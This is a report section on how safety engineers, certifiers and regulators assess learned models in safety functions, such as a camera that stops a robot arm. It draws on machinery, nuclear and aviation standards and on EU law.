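The model should also analyse each case several times, because developers usually build some randomness into its output. If it mentions the accumulator in nine runs out of ten, one user in ten will get a procedure that omits it. Combining several runs can help catch hazards that the model sometimes finds, but not those it never finds.

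Testers have to record the exact version of the model, the prompt, the settings and any documents the model can search, and repeat the test whenever one of these changes. An update that improves a model's average performance can still make it omit a hazard it used to find. Suppliers of many commercial chatbots run the model on their own servers and can replace it at any time, so the firm needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version or at least advance notice of changes. The contract should also forbid the supplier to train on the test cases.

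Retesting each new model version could become the biggest obstacle. If a supplier withdraws each version after six months and the experts need three months to run the test, the firm can use a validated version only half the time. A firm that can't retest quickly enough should let its engineers complete their own analysis first and use the model only to suggest additions.

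## What certifiers and regulators accept as proof

Even after thorough testing, a firm usually has to convince an outside body that a tool is safe enough to use. A certifier is an independent organisation that examines a product and confirms in writing that it meets a standard. A regulator enforces the law for a type of plant or product and can forbid its use. Both need rules about which evidence is sufficient, and committees are still writing many of those rules for learned models.

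Camera-based detection of people near machinery shows how far certifiers and regulators have got in deciding what proof to accept for AI tools. The function is easy to define, and certifiers already know how to assess the alternatives factories have, such as fences and light barriers.

### A camera that stops a robot arm

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a system they are developing at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. Three ceiling cameras watch the area around a robot arm in a production hall where trained workers walk and driverless carts carry goods. The arm must stop when a person comes near, but it should keep working when a cart does. Cages and light barriers would also protect the workers, but they limit how closely people and robots can share the space.

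The safety target comes from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls that grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. The researchers chose PL b, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and falls within SIL 1. This target is modest compared with the 2011 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, which called for PL d by default. The maximum failure rate for PL d is ten times lower.

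On a test set of 2,520 images, the model missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25%. The set deliberately included hard cases, such as people hidden behind objects, so the model would probably miss fewer people in ordinary use. The system can also use several images to decide whether to stop the arm. If it stops whenever it detects a person in any of nine consecutive images, and if the misses are independent, the probability of missing someone is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million. Kurzidem and colleagues compare this with the PL b limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and conclude that nine images would be enough.

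The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a probability per sequence of images and the other is a rate per hour. To convert between them, engineers need to know how often people approach the arm. Suppose each approach gives the system nine images in which to react. At one approach an hour, it would fail about 4 times in a million hours, within the limit of 10, but at ten approaches an hour it would fail about 40 times. Capturing nine images also leaves less time to stop the arm, as in the saw example.

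The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, as it was for the taxiway signs. Kurzidem and colleagues say the calculation holds only if there are no systematic errors, but they describe several. The model may miss someone who is bending down to tie a shoe, carrying a large box or wearing a fire-protection suit. If 1% of approaches are like this and the model misses the person in every image, ten approaches an hour lead to one miss every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the limit.

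As a fallback, the researchers use a conventional motion detector, which reacts to anything that moves, whatever its shape. It should catch many people in unusual poses, but it can't tell a person from a cart. If any movement stops the arm, every passing cart will stop it. If the system instead ignores movement that the model attributes to a cart, the fallback depends on the model it is meant to back up.

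### Where the machinery standards stop short

The researchers started from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, and the standards it refers to. These mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software. They give little guidance on which models to use, how to deal with insufficiencies, or which measurements would show that a model is safe. The researchers had to turn to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, for a method. Under it, developers write requirements, collect data, train a model, measure its performance and correct its weaknesses, repeating the process until the evidence supports a safety argument.

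Developers who can't meet a requirement in this cycle may renegotiate it. This can be legitimate, for example if they add a fence so that less depends on the camera. But a certifier should check that the risk to workers stays within the original limit. Otherwise developers could pass by lowering the requirement to whatever the model achieves.

A table in the software part of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction, meaning software that tries to repair errors in a running system, at SIL 2 or above. The entry does not cover a model that detects people, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advising against AI in general at those levels. Under IEC 61508, a developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" with a written justification.

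### Sorting AI by use and by technology

IET's guide recommended the approach in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers but contains no requirements for a certifier to check. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. To help fill the gap, it gives an example of a scheme that classifies AI by how a system uses it and what kind of AI it is. The table lists the usage levels, with invented examples for the robot arm.

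| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically | The model decides whether to stop the arm |
| A2 | It is part of the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | The model checks the camera lenses for dirt |
| B1 | Developers use it only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that decides when to stop the arm |
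| B2 | Developers use it only during development, and it leads to no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests scenes for engineers to test |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The model slows the arm when someone approaches, so a conventional scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | It is outside the safety function and separate enough to have no effect on it | The model counts passing carts on its own computer |

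The other part of the scheme is the technology class. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise the three classes in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Developers can build and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Existing standards cover only part of the work for class II, and existing techniques are not adequate for class III.

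At levels A to C, a developer can therefore treat class I technology much like other software. Class II technology needs additional methods, which the developer has to justify. The developer has no recognised way to show that the risk from class III technology is low enough, so should keep it out of the safety function. At level D, the class matters much less, because the safety case depends on proving that the AI is separate from the safety function.

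A network that recognises people is not in class I, since reviewers can't trace its behaviour to written requirements. It is in class II if its developer can find methods that make up for this, and in class III otherwise. The scheme leaves certifiers to determine whether such methods exist.

Level D is attractive because it avoids this problem, but a developer may claim it too readily. Flehmig and colleagues propose a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, two learned models estimate the leak rate and forecast how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A separate, conventional system shuts everything down if the hydrogen concentration becomes high enough to burn. Flehmig and colleagues assign their AI to level D because a wrong forecast can't stop the automatic shutdown.

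However, ISO/IEC gives as an example of level C an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. This forecast is meant to lower that demand by letting operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary. If operators can also shut the system down by hand, they might wait because of a reassuring forecast. The forecast therefore looks closer to level C. At that level, the developer has to show that the remaining protection is good enough when the forecast is wrong, and separate wiring alone doesn't show this. The models' test results are of limited help because the data came from hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel, not a ship.

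Another drawback of levels C and D is that a conventional scanner still has to stop the robot arm, so the factory keeps most of the restrictions that the camera was supposed to remove. A camera that replaces the scanner is at level A1, where safety is hardest to prove.

### Designs and criteria

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also describes ways to build a safer system around a model. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, present three designs from a late draft:

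- **Backup.** A simple function without AI takes over when the system detects unsafe conditions. For the arm, this could be a stop.
- **Supervision.** Fixed limits confine the model to safe actions, for example by capping the arm's speed whenever the model reports that nobody is near.
- **Redundancy.** Several models examine the same scene and the system combines their answers. The draft turns to this when developers have neither a backup nor safe limits.

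It makes sense to leave redundancy until last, because models with similar training often miss the same people. To make this less likely, the draft suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. A speed cap reduces the harm even when every model is wrong.

Developers who can't directly show compliance with existing standards are supposed to examine three stages: collecting data, training the model, and running it to produce outputs. At each stage, they choose the properties that matter, such as robustness, then the methods to achieve them and the criteria for acceptance. According to Egawa and Mariani, developers might set criteria for single pixels, images, sequences or whole datasets. For the robot arm, a criterion for sequences is more useful than one for images, because a worker is in danger when the system misses them for the whole approach. The developer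 still has to choose what figure is acceptable.

### The unfinished successor

A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is turning the report into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes the first part as requirements for developers to use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second as guidance. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples.

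The scope is largely the same as before, covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. BSI adds that the examples will discuss in general terms how security threats can affect safety. The main change is that the first part will contain requirements a certifier can check.

None of this is available yet. The comment period on the draft third part closed in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute belongs to the working group, call it the most promising upcoming standard. The safety consultancy exida is more doubtful. In a talk abstract, it says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones have yet to be found.

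In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) expects that anyone who had to defend AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, adds that people might one day be asked why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. For now, Kindermann wants developers to show the basics of safety management, such as controlled requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works, which they can do without waiting for the specification.

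### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It lists products that always need assessment by an outside body, including safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The list also includes such systems when manufacturers build them into machines instead of selling them separately.

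For these products, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must examine a sample of the design, each individual machine, or the manufacturer's full quality system. The manufacturer's own declaration that it has followed the relevant standards isn't enough. The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct the machine at any time.

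The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A frozen model learns during training but does not change once installed, so a manufacturer might argue that the rule does not apply to it. Relying on that argument to sell a person detector would be risky, because freezing a model removes only one of the reasons for outside scrutiny.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain product laws, including the machinery rules. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Machinery Regulation's requirements therefore apply first, so a manufacturer who plans to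 sell a camera-based stop function in 2027 can't use the postponement to justify delaying assessment.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a camera system may cover much less than its buyer assumes. The certifier may have assessed only the camera's electronics and the relay that stops the arm, or only the processor that runs the model. Either certificate could be accurate even if the model fails to recognise a worker in a fire suit. A certificate for the manufacturer's development process would not show how well the finished model performs.

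The buyer should check whether the certified function includes the model's decision, what level it reaches, and under what conditions. "PL d" might apply only to the conventional scanner, while the learned model beside it is at level D. The conditions matter as much as the level, because a certificate issued for good lighting and upright adults does not cover a night shift with someone kneeling by the arm. For comparison, the Swedish qualification at Ringhals covered one role on one type of component.

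### Nuclear regulators and a model that will sometimes fail

Nuclear regulators have more experience than most with software that is hard to justify. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes their work on AI so far. In 2023, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) supported research on a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and developers can explore a proposed use before anyone seeks approval. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases for the systems in the study to find out which parts would be hard to justify. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper of considerations for developing AI for nuclear uses. The paper gives developers a common starting point but does not specify what evidence would be enough for approval.

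The consultancy Adelard's report for ONR is advice to the regulator, not official policy. The report starts from the two kinds of evidence that British nuclear policy requires for any computer-based system. The developer must show excellence in production, from the first specification to the finished system. There must also be a thorough, independent assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose.

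Learned models cause difficulties for both good production practice and independent assessment. Good practice works in conventional software because each phase finds and removes mistakes from earlier phases. Nobody can trace mistakes this way through a trained network, so compliance with good practice is weaker evidence. Independent assessors also have fewer tools. They can prove by analysis that the program running a person detector will not crash, but they have to rely mostly on testing to show that the detector recognises people.

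Adelard also explains why engineers learn less from testing a learned model than from testing a conventional program. Testers normally concentrate on boundary values, because a program's behaviour between them is predictable. If a conventional scanner detects a test object at one metre and at three metres, engineers can usually explain why it will detect the object at two. A learned model can fail far from any boundary that testers would expect. Adelard also warns against relying on a model's own confidence scores during operation.

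Adelard concludes that nobody can yet show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be. The safety case must instead show that the wider system tolerates the component's failures, or detects them and recovers in time, and that the benefits of using AI outweigh the remaining risk. A developer could meet the first condition with a separate scanner that stops the robot arm when it detects a person, regardless of the model's output. Human supervision would be a poor substitute, since nobody in a control room could notice that the model had missed a person and stop the arm within a second. Adelard also cites the concern that human supervisors may be there mainly to take the blame.

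### Aviation and the assurance of learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose draft guidance Werner and colleagues followed, puts more weight on how developers produce the model. It calls this approach learning assurance. As in AMLAS, developers set requirements for the data and the model, train the model, and verify it on new data. They then convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again. The process ends with an independent check of the data and the learning steps.

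The second verification would be just as useful in a factory. Developers often compress a network to fit a small processor. The compressed version may miss people the original detected, and a test report on the original would not show this.

Butler and Finelli's calculations showed that no one can test flight software for long enough to prove the failure rates it needs, so aviation authorities already rely heavily on evidence about the development process. An aircraft also can't switch off in mid-air, which makes it harder to rely on a safe stop when a component fails. Nuclear operators can often keep a conventional protection system and treat AI as an addition, so they don't need to trust the model as much. Weld inspection relies on blind trials because qualification bodies can put known flaws into test pieces.

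These reasons explain the differences but don't show that each approach works. EASA expects that checks designed for learned models can partly replace the lost link between requirements and code, while Adelard doubts that good practice can do much to prevent errors in most such models. There is no long service record to show which is right. A robot arm can stop safely within a second or so, which favours the nuclear approach for person detection. Learning assurance would still help keep the number of failures low.

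### Clear goals and missing methods

Kurzidem and colleagues complain that the goal of safe AI is clear but the methods and tools for reaching it are not. The complaint is only partly fair, because developers already have plenty of methods to choose from. ISO/IEC covers data preparation, the choice of metrics, simulation, physical tests, redundancy and the analysis of failures in training.

They do not link methods to levels. IEC 61508 has tables that recommend particular techniques for conventional software at each SIL. The developer of a person detector has no comparable table showing which measures are enough for PL b and which for PL d. The goals are also less clear than they seem, because PL b limits dangerous failures per hour but does not specify how many people the model may miss per image or per approach. Developers have to work this out themselves, and the nine-image calculation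 shows how easily they can get it wrong.

Leaving methods open can be reasonably defended. Adelard points out that AI development changes so fast that any definition of good practice may soon be outdated. A fixed list could also encourage developers to complete every item without asking whether the machine is safe. But without more guidance, two certifiers can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a small manufacturer can't predict what approval will cost.

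Standards could fill part of the gap by specifying the test and leaving the choice of model open, as ENIQ does for weld inspection. A blind trial for person detection could require workers who crouch, carry boxes and wear protective suits, and could count missed approaches instead of missed images. This would expose many weak detectors, but it would not prove PL b. At ten approaches an hour, PL b allows one missed approach in a million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent approaches without a miss. A developer aiming for PL b will need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, or other strong evidence besides the trial.
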